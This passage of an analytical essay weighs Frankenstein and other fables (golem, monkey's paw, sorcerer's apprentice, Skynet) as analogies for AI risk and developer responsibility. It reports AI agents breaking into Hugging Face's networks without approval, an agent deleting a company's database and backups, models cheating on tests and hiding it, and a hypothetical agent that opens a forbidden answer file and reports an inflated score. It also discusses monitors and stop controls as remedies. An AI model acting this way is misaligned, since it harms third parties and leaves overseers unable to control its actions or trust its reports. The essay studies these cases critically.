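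Latour and Winner disagree about what care requires. For Latour it requires more intervention, and the goal "must not be to stop innovating". Winner thought it might mean dismantling the technology. He doubted that regulation would do much, because the decision to use a technology at all usually matters more than the rules for using it, and he suspected that new rules would often be "a more elegant administrative facade" on old practices. He proposed "epistemological Luddism", in which groups of people would agree to disconnect themselves from a system for a time, without destroying it, and study what they missed to learn how it had affected them. He admitted that this was a method of inquiry and not a solution.

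Greenbaum and Gerstein therefore read the novel much as Winner did, but recommend the kind of remedy he distrusted. For Latour, an AI developer has a duty of care and can keep building, while for Winner that duty may end in switching the system off. The philosopher Neyrat, in *The "Political Ecology" of Bruno Latour*, criticises Latour for promoting technological development, and the comparison with children does seem to favour such development. Unlike parents, engineers can decide that what they made was a bad design, and sometimes they should.

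An essay in The New Atlantis on the novel and bioethics makes the best reply to Latour, and to the blame argument generally. It accepts that Victor should have loved and provided for the creature, but argues that he was unfit to do so because the pride that led him to make it had already spoiled his judgement. While he worked, he saw his materials and not a person who would depend on him. When he tore up the companion, he was again thinking about something grand, the fate of humanity, and not about the being in front of him. On this account, Victor's overreach led him to abandon the creature, so nobody can condemn the abandonment while excusing the overreach.

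The New Atlantis essay is about human embryos, which it treats as persons, and that part of its argument applies to AI only with a separate argument that AI systems are persons too. The part about motives transfers more easily. A company that rushes to build a system because it fears its rivals will probably still fear them when it has to decide whether to delay or withdraw the system. Telling such a company to be responsible is not enough unless someone outside it can force it to be. Greenbaum and Gerstein accept this, and write that stewardship "cannot be voluntary".

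### Dismissal

Asimov was tired of the robot that destroys its maker, and some scholars think the plot has distorted the debate about AI. Michael Falk, a literary scholar at the University of Kent when he wrote on the subject, calls the problem "Frankenstein Syndrome", a "fearful fascination with superintelligent agents". In *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), he argues that the fear is rooted in a cultural myth that Shelley's novel made powerful. He also argues that the AI systems of his day were too stupid to rebel, and that certain companies and intellectuals gain by overstating the systems' intelligence. Although he calls superintelligence "certainly a possibility", he concludes that the public should pay less attention to it and more to the stupid machines already running parts of their lives.

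Falk uses "stupidity" in a fairly exact sense taken from Immanuel Kant. Stupidity of understanding is lacking the concepts to make sense of a situation, which a person can cure by learning. Someone with a stupidity of judgement has the concepts but applies them in the wrong place, and learning more concepts only creates more chances to misapply them.

Falk's main example is GoogLeNet, an image-recognition program that won a leading competition in 2014. Shown 150,000 new pictures, it had the right answer among its top five guesses 93.33 per cent of the time. By Falk's reckoning, it could identify about 6,000 concepts. Yet people could make it give an absurd answer with full confidence by rotating an object, pasting one picture into another or altering a few pixels. It could not detect when a picture was of a kind it couldn't handle. Falk also gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a sentence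 about a woman who walked into a boardroom "wearing...", and the model completed it with a high school uniform.

The claim about the myth does not show that the fear is false. Sailors told stories about enormous single waves for centuries, and many scientists doubted them until instruments on a North Sea gas platform recorded one in 1995. A danger can resemble a story because storytellers noticed something real, or by coincidence. Winner expected critics to say that he was reviving an "old and discredited myth", and asked in reply whether they meant the book or the motion picture. That is a good reply to critics who know Frankenstein only from the film, in which the creature is given a stolen criminal brain, but it would not satisfy a critic who wanted evidence.

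The resemblance can make the fear weaker evidence of danger. Somebody who grew up on films about killer robots might expect a rebellion whatever the machines were like, so that expectation is almost no evidence of what the machines will do. This is a reason to ignore that person's fear, but not to believe that the machines won't rebel. It also applies more to the general public than to an engineer who describes what a particular model did in a test, because the test results don't come from films the engineer may have seen.

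Falk's argument therefore depends on his claim about what the machines can do, which is now out of date. He was right that GoogLeNet would never rebel, but it only sorted pictures into a thousand categories. Since the Hugging Face attack it has been clear that an agent can take a goal, make a plan, change the plan when it runs into trouble and involve real people without being asked, as One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents* points out.

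Falk's diagnosis of bad judgement has held up much better. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, describe an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all the backups. Another agent got someone into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. Both agents completed the task, but neither showed the judgement to see that its method was unacceptable. Falk suggests worrying about stupidity instead of losing control, but great capability combined with poor judgement is one of the main ways people could lose control, and it is much of what developers fear. Falk comes close to saying this himself when he cites the obedient iron man in Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, whose masters have to stop him from levelling a city.

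A more recent sceptic, the computer scientist Cal Newport, criticises how people describe such incidents. One of the agents in the July attack wrote in its reasoning that this was "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport observes that a line like this makes readers picture a humanlike being that reflects on its conduct and plots against people. He also mentions other commentators' suggestion that the agents ran on a model tuned to cooperate, which would make their messages to one another less surprising. His caution about reading a character into a machine's text is sensible, but the incident is no less serious for it, because the agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not anything inside them resembled plotting.

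### Diversion

Alberto Garzón, an economist and former Spanish government minister, objects to the image of a creature that has slipped out of its designer's control. In *Have we lost control over AI?*, Garzón (2026) calls the monster a convenient story that "distracts us from the doctor". He does not dismiss the danger, and he believes the engineers mean what they say.

Garzón builds on an argument by the writer Richard Seymour. In Garzón's account of it, an AI system can act only because people have built the computers it runs on, given it access to other systems and set its goals. Garzón adds that AI has no consciousness and that "all its internal objectives are programmed in advance". He concludes that AI, like a nuclear bomb, can kill people only as the instrument of somebody who has decided to use it. In his view, people who talk about lost control are therefore hiding the owners, and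 the remedy is to limit the owners' power. He would prefer a debate about nearer risks, such as employers using AI to watch their workers. Galbraith (2026), in *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine*, similarly asks whether the companies that warn of a risk should be the ones to handle it.

This sounds like the blame argument because both are aimed at the makers. But writers such as Zehnder think the creature is loose and want its maker to take responsibility for it, while Garzón denies that it ever got loose.

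His premise about objectives is wrong for these systems. Developers choose a model's structure, its data and a measure of success. Training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model in small steps that improve its score. At first the score usually depends on how well the model predicts the next piece of a text, and later on rewards for results such as passing a test. Developers do not write the habits that the model acquires this way. Training strengthens whatever earns the reward, so the cheating that insiders described to Axios can arise without any programmer asking for it. Greenbaum and Gerstein describe the result as patterns so numerous that even the designers "cannot reliably predict what they'll produce".

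AI researchers had this argument long before language models existed. Arthur Samuel claimed that machines return only what people put in. In a reply that Winner quotes, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, agreed that a reliable computer does only what it is instructed to do, but said "it does not follow that the programmer therefore has full knowledge" of what will happen.

Users also cannot fix an agent's conduct simply by telling it what they want. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes an agent that acted without its user's approval after she had explicitly told it not to. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) explains why using an agent involves some loss of control. An agent is useful because people can give it a goal and some limits and let it choose the means. Nobody would take a driverless taxi if passengers had to specify every turn of the wheel, and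 in an emergency there is no time to consult anyone.

Seymour's claim, as Garzón reports it, is partly right about the Hugging Face attack. The agents exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment and reached another company's networks "without the knowledge or approval of any human", according to Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*. Their access went well beyond what people had permitted. But the agents still depended on human infrastructure, because the models themselves never left OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, somebody could have found the machines and, presumably, switched them off.

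Garzón's better argument is that political responsibility lies with whoever decided to deploy a system without controls, even when it behaves in unforeseen ways. The argument holds even if nobody programmed the system's objectives. It also fits the companies' plans. One Useful Thing notes that they want agents that work for long periods without human intervention, so the lack of supervision would be intentional.

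Winner saw how easily people could use unpredictability as an excuse. If programmers cannot know what their program will do, they can deny responsibility for the damage, and everyone who works in a complicated organisation can point to "vast webs of extenuating circumstances". Garzón is right to refuse that excuse, because a company that chooses to build something it cannot predict is answerable for that choice.

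But Garzón confuses being answerable for a system with controlling it when he concludes that a minority "has always held that control". OpenAI could be entirely to blame for the attack on Hugging Face without having directed it. The distinction affects the remedy, because a government that took over the AI companies and kept training models by the same methods would get the same unpredictable behaviour. If researchers solved alignment instead, the present owners would have systems that reliably did what they wanted, and Garzón would have more reason to fear those owners.

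## Where the comparison fits AI development and where it fails

Garzón and the writers he criticises draw opposite lessons from *Frankenstein*. Counting the resemblances between Victor and OpenAI will not show who is right, because a resemblance supports a conclusion only if it is relevant to it. Philosophers and psychologists who study analogy have tried to work out when a resemblance is relevant.

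### How an analogy yields a conclusion

An argument from analogy compares a familiar case, the source, with a less familiar one, the target. Because the two are alike in some known respects, the arguer concludes that the target has, or may have, a further feature of the source. Here the source is the novel and the target is AI development. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher who argued in 1785 that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

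The philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. The known similarities are the positive analogy and the known differences are the negative analogy, terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. The feature the arguer wants to infer in the target, which for Reid was life, always starts out neutral.

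Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules among swans as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody would expect congruent line segments to do so. Hesse therefore required the known similarities to be causally linked, in the source, to the feature being carried over to the target. She also ruled out an analogy if the target was known to lack anything essential to that link.

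In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) defines two situations as analogous if "the same system of relations" holds in both, even if the things in them look nothing alike. A computer program can therefore be analogous to Frankenstein's creature. According to her structure-mapping theory, people are more likely to carry over a relation from one situation to the other if it belongs to a connected system than if it is an isolated fact. This may be why the *Frankenstein* comparison is so persuasive. Once a reader has matched Victor with a company and the creature with its model, the rest of the chain (desertion, misery, revenge) seems to follow.

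A close comparison can still mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but what they share is cold, which makes life less likely, so ancient Mars is the better candidate for life.

Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, proposes two tests. First, the source must contain a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature the arguer wants to transfer. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. Some writers blame Victor for making the creature, and others blame him for deserting it. Their arguments rely on different connections, so a difference that defeats one may not affect the other.

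Eight features of the novel have obvious counterparts in AI development, though few of them match well.

| In the novel | In AI development | Match |
|---|---|---|
| One student works alone and in secret | Companies with investors compete with one another | Negative, apart from some secrecy |
| Victor keeps quiet about the killer | Developers warn the public | Negative |
| Victor deserts the creature on its first night | Companies go on training and testing models, and sometimes withdraw them | Mostly negative |
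| There is one creature | A model can run as thousands of copies | Negative, in a way that adds to the danger |
| A few found books form the creature's mind | Pretraining on vast amounts of text forms a model | Partly positive |
| The creature suffers | Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer | Neutral |
| Victor recoils from a face | Developers increasingly cite measured behaviour | Negative for Victor's first fear, positive for his later one |
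| Victor destroys the unfinished companion | Companies consider not building or not releasing a next model | Positive for not building, weaker for not releasing |

### The maker's conduct

Victor has no investors, outside del Toro's film, and no rivals who know how to animate a body. When he destroys the companion and keeps his method secret, he ends the whole enterprise. If one frontier AI developer gave up, the others would continue. This difference is critical for anyone who argues from the novel that a maker should simply stop. Stopping AI development might still be right, but it would take an agreement among companies and governments, and Shelley's plot contains nothing like that.

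AI development partly shares Frankenstein's secrecy, because outsiders know little about models that companies have not released. Amodei has proposed embedding evaluators inside the companies to correct this.

The comparison fails more clearly on Victor's silence. He let the court condemn Justine, while developers have written essays, signed letters and addressed the Security Council. Calling Hinton a modern Victor because he regrets his work overlooks how differently the two men acted on their regret. Victor's silence also kept others from questioning him or looking for the creature, whereas anyone can ask a developer who warns in public what the warning is based on.

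Like Victor, who agreed to make a companion for the creature when he already knew it had killed, most of the developers who have warned about AI are still building it. Their reasons differ. Hunt told WBUR that Victor agreed out of a sort of guilt, because he thought he owed the creature company. Developers usually cite their rivals and the benefits of the technology.

AI developers have not deserted their systems the way Victor deserted his creature. A company normally keeps working on a model after it first runs, watches how people use it and can take it off the market. The closest thing to desertion is publishing a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Anyone can then copy the weights, and the company cannot recall them.

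The abandonment reading has a less obvious problem with causes. In the novel, the creature's maker deserts it, other people reject it, and it takes revenge out of misery. A neglected AI system can do harm without being miserable, through a fault that nobody found. Neglect leads to harm in both cases, but Hesse asked for causes of the same kind. These differ enough that the remedy for a model is testing and repair rather than the kindness and company the creature needed.

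A developer who stays with a system, as Victor should have done under the abandonment reading, can still make it worse. The creature went wrong while Victor was away, but models learn to cheat while developers are training them.

### What the maker has made

Much of Shelley's plot follows from the creature being the only one of its kind. It begs Victor for a companion, and he fears that the two would have children who might threaten humanity. An AI model, by contrast, can run as thousands of copies from its first day, and an operator with enough computers can start another in minutes. The copies all have the same weights and therefore the same faults, and they can work together, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face.

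Textbooks on reasoning usually say that the more differences there are between two cases, the weaker the analogy. This difference does weaken the analogy, but it also makes the AI case more worrying than the novel. It gives researchers an advantage too, because Victor could observe only one creature living one life, while a developer can run the same test on a model a thousand times and count how often it misbehaves.

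The creature's education is a better match, in that nobody chose its reading with its character in mind. It learns what people are like from *Paradise Lost*, a volume of Plutarch's *Lives* and Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which it finds in a bag in a wood. Plutarch makes it admire peaceful lawgivers, though it admits that it might have felt differently if a young soldier "burning for glory and slaughter" had introduced it to humanity. It also reads Victor's journal, which it finds in the pocket of its stolen clothes, and learns how much its appearance disgusted him.

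Like the creature, AI models acquire much of their character from text that people wrote for other purposes. But the creature wanted food, warmth and affection before it could read, and it used the books to make sense of those wants. A model has no such life before pretraining, which produces its initial tendencies from far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Developers then change those tendencies by further training. Shelley's account supports the modest idea that a mind's sources affect its conduct, but developers cannot use it to predict which texts would produce which conduct.

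Of the points where we don't yet know whether the comparison fits, the most important for ethics is whether AI systems suffer. The creature says it suffers, and the novel gives readers no reason to doubt it. A model can produce similar sentences, but it learned from text in which people describe their own pain, so the sentences are weak evidence that it feels any. Researchers have no agreed test for suffering in AI systems. Some developers take precautions anyway. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly in case the models' interests matter morally.

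If AI systems can suffer, developers have duties towards them much like the ones Victor neglected. Otherwise, developers owe a duty of care only to people, and the creature's plea on the glacier has no counterpart. Greenbaum and Gerstein's proposals would make sense either way, because they protect litigants and patients.

### A diagnosis of method

Which of the eight features matter depends on the conclusion being argued for, and some arguments need almost none of them. The Brazilian computer scientist Nina da Hora (2026) applies the novel to facial recognition in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, a paper for a June conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Da Hora focuses on Victor's method of taking bodies apart and assembling the pieces into something new, and sets aside the usual worry about lost control.

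In the paper's example, a facial recognition system starts with a surveillance image of about 2 million pixel values. It crops the face, marks five points on it and warps it into a standard pose of 12,544 pixels. It then compresses the result into 512 numbers, called an embedding. To identify somebody, it compares two embeddings and reports a match if their similarity score passes a threshold.

Da Hora casts the embedding as the creature and the institution that runs the system as the maker. The victim is the person whose face was encoded, because police or welfare officials trust the numbers and the person cannot challenge them. Da Hora finds the same pattern in predictive policing, where software turns a neighbourhood's record of reported crime into a risk score and the residents live with the extra patrols. Da Hora argues that greater accuracy would not solve this and that institutions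 should stop using such embeddings to decide people's rights and access.

This use of the novel has an advantage over most comparisons with runaway AI because the software really does the dismantling and reassembly, and the comparison doesn't rely on how Shelley's story ends. It fails where Shelley's creature suffers and argues its own case, since an embedding feels nothing. The comparison also cannot support abolition by itself, because an appeals procedure would provide the missing way to challenge a match. Da Hora's case for abolition depends more on a separate historical claim that any standard face carries over old racial judgements about whose face counts as normal.

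### Which of Victor's fears the developers share

Victor's first fear in *Frankenstein* was no evidence of danger. He was reacting to the creature's looks, and it had not yet done anything.

The younger De Lacey makes the same mistake when he attacks the creature on sight. His blind father, who can judge the creature only by its words, finds them sincere. Judging by words is the better method, but it would not be enough with an AI system, which may produce cover stories like those that insiders described to Axios.

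By the time Victor is in Orkney, the creature has murdered William and framed Justine. Victor fears what a second being might do because of what the first has done, though he admits that he is "alike ignorant" of her dispositions.

The developers' alarm in 2026 is much closer to this later fear. A model has no face to recoil from, and its manner is usually pleasant. Amodei pointed to an attack that AI agents had carried out, and the employees who spoke to Axios described cheating and concealment in tests. The extinction statement of 2023 is harder to place, because its signatories had no comparable record to point to, and many were reasoning from how quickly AI was improving. Victor never had that kind of fear, though he should have during the two years before the creature woke, when he was giving enormous strength to a being whose character he knew nothing about.

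The developers' fears only partly resemble Victor's on Orkney. His creature had killed a child, while the agents had broken into computers, and it is a longer step from a break-in to human extinction than from one murder to more murders. But the developers have better evidence in one respect, because they can compare several models over many trials. Victor generalised from one creature, which he had deserted, and did not consider that a companion he looked after might turn out differently.

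Victor's later fear is also less rational than it first appears. He has good reasons to destroy the companion he is making, but he does so only after he looks up and sees the creature grinning at the window, where it has come to see whether he is keeping his promise. He reads "malice and treachery" in its face and, "trembling with passion", tears the companion apart. He then banishes "every thought that could lead to a different conclusion". A developer can also start from real evidence and become more certain than the evidence allows, so a developer's test results are more useful to outsiders than the strength of the developer's feelings about them.

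Victor's decision about the companion resembles one that AI companies now face. He has seen what his first creation did and must decide whether to finish another. But he destroys her before she is alive, when she cannot yet hurt anyone. A trained model can already act even if the company keeps it internal, as OpenAI's agents did during an internal test. Victor's refusal therefore corresponds to not training a model, and only loosely to not releasing one.

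Refusal also has different consequences in the two cases. Victor's refusal leads to the deaths of Clerval and Elizabeth because the creature wants revenge. A company that declines to build a model gives up its benefits and may fall behind a rival, but a model that was never built cannot take revenge. The novel is therefore not evidence that declining to build one is dangerous.

### The author chose the ending

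Even if every row of the table had matched, the novel would not show that AI is likely to end in disaster. Bartha's first test requires a connection in the source, and the only connection here, between the creature's desertion and its murders, is one that Shelley invented. By contrast, when Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning, he had seen them attract electricity in his laboratory and had listed twelve properties that this electricity shared with lightning. He still wanted the prediction tested, and wrote, "Let the experiment be made."

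Later storytellers changed the Frankenstein story freely. Whale gave the creature a criminal's brain and del Toro removed most of its murders, though neither had learned anything new about artificial beings. Shelley could just as easily have had the De Laceys take the creature in, but that would have made a poor horror story. Nobody can learn from these stories how often projects like Victor's fail. Counting many stories would not help either, since it would mostly measure which plots authors and publishers prefer.

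Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years, argued against treating fiction as evidence about the future in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He was tired of people answering him with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Storytellers have to entertain, and he quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's remark that films do not show humanity going extinct without warning because this would be no fun. Yudkowsky argues that correcting for that bias would not be enough, because an author has to choose a single outcome, down to the colour of a character's earrings, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. He illustrates this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent.

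His deeper point is that evidence should narrow the possibilities before anyone considers a specific one. He calls the plot of *The Matrix* a 100-bit proposition. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so it takes 100 bits to single out one among 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones. Someone with 98 bits would have narrowed the field to four, and only then would it make sense to ask about *The Matrix* by name. Someone who starts with the film, or by asking whether AI will be like Frankenstein's creature, has skipped nearly all of that narrowing. The Frankenstein question also makes people think about one angry being instead of the many kinds of system that developers might build.

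Yudkowsky argues that audiences, without believing the films, treat them as history from somewhere else, as if the nuclear war in *The Terminator* had happened on another planet. He caught himself doing this when someone cited a weak character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a reason to doubt that computer implants would make people much cleverer. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending somebody who had never existed. Shelley's creature makes the same mistake when it reads *Paradise Lost* "as a true history" and decides that Satan represents its condition better than Adam does.

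In *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight*, the computer engineer Wei Dai accepts that fiction supplies little evidence but argues that it can supply insight. Human beings, unlike a reasoner with unlimited computing power, have not considered every hypothesis, so a story can present them with a new one that deserves a probability well above zero. One reader objected that in a sane world people would get such ideas from serious analysis of the future. That would be better, but no such analysis existed when *Frankenstein* was published in 1818.

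In Orkney, Victor worries that the companion might not keep the creature's bargain. Developers have a similar problem, because good behaviour in one model does not guarantee it in the next. This idea is worth taking seriously, and researchers can test it without assuming anything about Shelley's plot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an analogy may show that a hypothesis deserves investigation without making it probable to any particular degree. Commentators can reasonably use the novel to suggest hypotheses, but many write as if the comparison also made those hypotheses probable.

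Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025) finds the story most interesting "after the eyes open", when the question is what makers owe to what they have made. These duties do not depend on how often such beings turn violent, so a reader can conclude that deserting a helpless, suffering being is wrong without knowing how many do.

Courts also extend duties by analogy. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a ginger-beer manufacturer owed reasonable care to a consumer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in the bottle, since the harm was foreseeable and the consumer could not inspect the contents first. A later court applied the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. Another declined to apply it to a defective crane because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about its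 defects. None of these rulings required an estimate of how often such defects occur. One could similarly argue that AI developers owe care to outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no chance to inspect the agents that attacked it. *Donoghue* supports that argument better than *Frankenstein* does, since it has legal force and concerns a product without feelings. The novel is the closer model for duties towards the system itself, if it can suffer.

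The preface to the 1818 first edition denies "the remotest degree of serious faith" in the creature's animation, but claims to have preserved "the truth of the elementary principles of human nature". On those terms, the novel is a better guide to how an ambitious and frightened maker might behave than to how his creation will.

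## Other stories used in its place

Norbert Wiener, who wrote at length about how machines might behave, relied mostly on tales of magic to explain it. Writers on AI today also use Pandora, Prometheus, the Terminator films and the life of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. These stories differ in what goes wrong and who is to blame, so choosing one often means choosing a remedy too.

### Wiener's fables

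In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener took from childhood fairy tales the lesson that anyone who finds a djinnee in a bottle should leave it there. Later he became more interested in how magic carries out an order. In "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs, a soldier back from India owns a dried paw that grants wishes. He is about to throw it on the fire when his host rescues it and wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the host's son works brings news that the son has died in an accident and the company is offering his parents £200. They wish him back, hear a knock in the dark, and use the last wish to send the ghost away.

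Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) draws the lesson that magic is "singularly literal-minded", because it grants what people ask for and not what they intend. Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant "the extermination of your own side", unless the definition of victory included survival.

Jacobs's story fits this lesson less well than Wiener suggests. A holy man had enchanted the paw to show that defying fate was foolish, so it might well have punished a carefully worded wish too. But Wiener's argument about machines does not depend on the story. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back if something is going wrong. If a machine does its own checking and nobody can inspect it until it has finished, nobody can correct a mistake in the original instruction. Wiener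 wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric devices unless it had "a handle by which I could take over control".

In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot remember the words that stop it. He splits it with an axe, and both halves go on fetching water until his master comes home and ends the spell. Wiener (1960) used the poem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* to argue that a remedy can come too late. If the boy had needed to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

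Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output. The owner can halt the machine at any time, but unsold bottles may bankrupt him before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. A stop command is therefore of little use to someone who does not know when to give it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles are sound but he cannot stand because he receives no signals from them about his position.

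Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern "Monsters"?* finds a more hopeful lesson in the poem, since the master averts disaster by using the same magic more skilfully. On this view, better technology can solve the problems that technology creates, whereas *Frankenstein* is a warning to be cautious beforehand. The hopeful reading depends on someone having the master's skill, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence suggests that no AI developer has it yet.

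The golem hardly figures in Wiener's book, despite the title, though he does call the machine its "modern counterpart". In Jewish tradition a golem is an artificial being, usually made of clay, that a learned man brings to life. In the best-known version, Rabbi Judah Löw of Prague animates one with the name of God and removes the name before each Sabbath so that the golem can rest. One week he forgets, and he has to stop it in the middle of a rampage. According to The New Atlantis (2013), golems very rarely got out of control in early modern tales, and the Prague story took its full form only in the twentieth century. By the 1960s it was familiar enough for the historian Gershom Scholem to tell it at the dedication of an Israeli computer, which he named "Golem Aleph", or Golem No. 1, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss*. Unlike Victor or the apprentice, Löw has a reliable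 way to stop his creation, and it gets out of control because he forgets a routine step.

### Pandora, Prometheus, Skynet and Oppenheimer

In September 2026 the Canadian columnist Pam Frampton compared AI to Pandora's box in *Ignoring AI warning could be the death of us all* (Frampton, 2026). She retells how Zeus gave Pandora a box and told her never to open it, and how her curiosity let pain and sorrow into the world. She urges people to heed the warnings of AI's creators before AI "fully escapes". The myth has no partial escape, because Pandora cannot put anything back. It therefore fits publishing a model's weights, which nobody can undo, better than training a model that the company could still delete. The Greek poet Hesiod's version also includes a timely warning, in which Prometheus tells his brother Epimetheus to accept no gifts from Zeus, but Epimetheus accepts Pandora.

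The Prometheus myth can support either side of the argument about AI. *Frankenstein in Fact and Fiction* (Skidelsky, 2024) contrasts Mary Shelley's "modern Prometheus", a warning against pride, with the hero of her husband Percy's *Prometheus Unbound* (1820), who rebels for humanity's sake from "the purest and truest motives". In Percy's version, the harm comes from the tyrant who chains Prometheus to a rock, and the remedy is to free him. Anyone who sees AI developers as this second Prometheus will probably see the regulator as the villain.

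Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels, is a military computer network that becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war to destroy humanity. People use the name for any machine that hates its makers, but in the 1991 sequel Skynet attacks after its alarmed operators try to switch it off, so its motive could as easily be self-preservation as hatred. In the same film, Miles Dyson, the engineer whose work leads to Skynet, learns what will happen from a machine sent back from the future and helps to destroy his own research. He is the best informed of the frightened makers in these stories, and he has better evidence of the danger than any real developer will ever have.

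Storytellers have given a similar shape to the life of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In the popular version, he watches the first test, thinks of a line from Hindu scripture about becoming death, "the destroyer of worlds", and regrets his work for the rest of his life. The well-known clip of him reciting the line comes from a television documentary made twenty years after the test. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023) ends with an invented conversation in which he tells Einstein he believes they have started a chain reaction that will destroy the world. Such scenes make his regret look like prophecy, but they are not reliable evidence of what nuclear scientists warned of or whether they were right.

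Skidelsky treats another bomb scientist, the mathematician John von Neumann, as a real-life Frankenstein. He says von Neumann agreed that the scientists were creating a monster but thought it would be unethical not to do whatever they knew was feasible. Skidelsky takes these words from Benjamín Labatut's *The MANIAC* (2023), a novel that mixes documented remarks with invented testimony. Readers need to know whether the words are documented or invented before using them as evidence of a maker's fear.

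The atomic bomb also differs from the broom and the creature because it did what its makers designed it to do. The harm came from a government's decision to use it. The Oppenheimer story therefore suits Garzón's view that AI is an instrument of its owners, but it is of little use for understanding a system that misbehaves.

| Story | Cause of the harm | Whose fault | Does fear come in time? | Remedy |
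|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* | A deserted creature takes revenge | The maker's, for deserting it or for making it | Only before the companion lives | Care for it, or never make it |
| Golem | A servant keeps going without supervision | The maker's, for skipping a routine | Barely | Stop it regularly |
| Monkey's paw | A wish omits something that matters | The user's, for a careless wish | Yes, but the user ignores a warning | Word the wish better, or make none |
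| Sorcerer's apprentice | A tool does not stop | The user's, for starting what he cannot stop | No | A stop command, or a master |
| Pandora | A release that nobody can reverse | The user's, for opening the box | Yes, but nobody heeds the warning | Keep it shut |
| Prometheus, in Percy Shelley's version | A tyrant punishes a benefactor | The tyrant's | The maker expects punishment and accepts it | Free the maker |
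| Skynet | A machine turns on people | The makers', for giving it weapons | In the sequel, thanks to time travel | Destroy it |
| Oppenheimer | A government uses a weapon that works | Shared by scientists and government | Too late, in the popular version | Political control |

In several of these stories, the person at fault did not make the dangerous thing. The old man did not enchant the paw, and the apprentice learned his spell from someone else. A company that calls its model's failures monkey's-paw problems may therefore be shifting blame onto customers for writing bad instructions, when the company decided how literally the model would take those instructions.

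### One cheating agent and four repairs

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to raise a program's score on a set of tests and forbids it from opening the answer file. The agent opens the file, copies the answers into the program and reports a much better score.

Someone thinking of the monkey's paw would look for the fault in the request. The company asked for a high score when it wanted a good program, so it should score the program on tests the agent has never seen and count any broken rule as a failure. Someone thinking of the apprentice would ask why nobody stopped the agent when it reached for the file. They would add a monitor to detect the attempt and give a person the authority to halt the run. This would limit the damage but would not make the agent less inclined to cheat.

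If the agent is another Skynet, better wording won't help, because a hostile system would look for some other way to do harm. The company should cut off the agent's access to anything important and stop using it. If the comparison is instead to *Frankenstein*, read as a story about abandonment, the company set the agent to work and then ignored it. The agent may have been bending smaller rules for weeks. The remedy is for someone accountable for the results to keep supervising and correcting it.

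A company that chose a repair based on a story could easily waste its effort. It can instead test the possible causes by running the agent again under different conditions. If the agent still opens the file after the company has made the rule unmistakable, unclear wording was not the cause. If it does damage even when that cannot raise the score, hostility becomes more plausible. The company can also check logs of earlier runs for smaller offences that were overlooked. More than one diagnosis could be correct, so a company could sensibly both improve the scoring and add a monitor.

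The July attack on Hugging Face counts against the simplest version of the monkey's paw, because an agent that wrote "We should not" evidently understood that it was doing something wrong. A deeper version still holds, because the wish that matters most may be the reward used in training rather than the sentence a user types, and an agent may have earned that reward by breaking rules it understood.

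Sometimes none of the stories suggests the right fix. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling Claude that it was welcome to cheat, since that would help researchers understand the tasks. Changing the wording worked, which fits "The Monkey's Paw", but a reader of that story would have added more prohibitions.

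### The stories developers choose

Wiener thought machines were attractive partly because people could avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by placing it on "a mechanical device which one cannot fully understand". He compared this to giving blank cartridges to some members of a firing squad. A story that leaves out the maker could help people avoid responsibility in a similar way.

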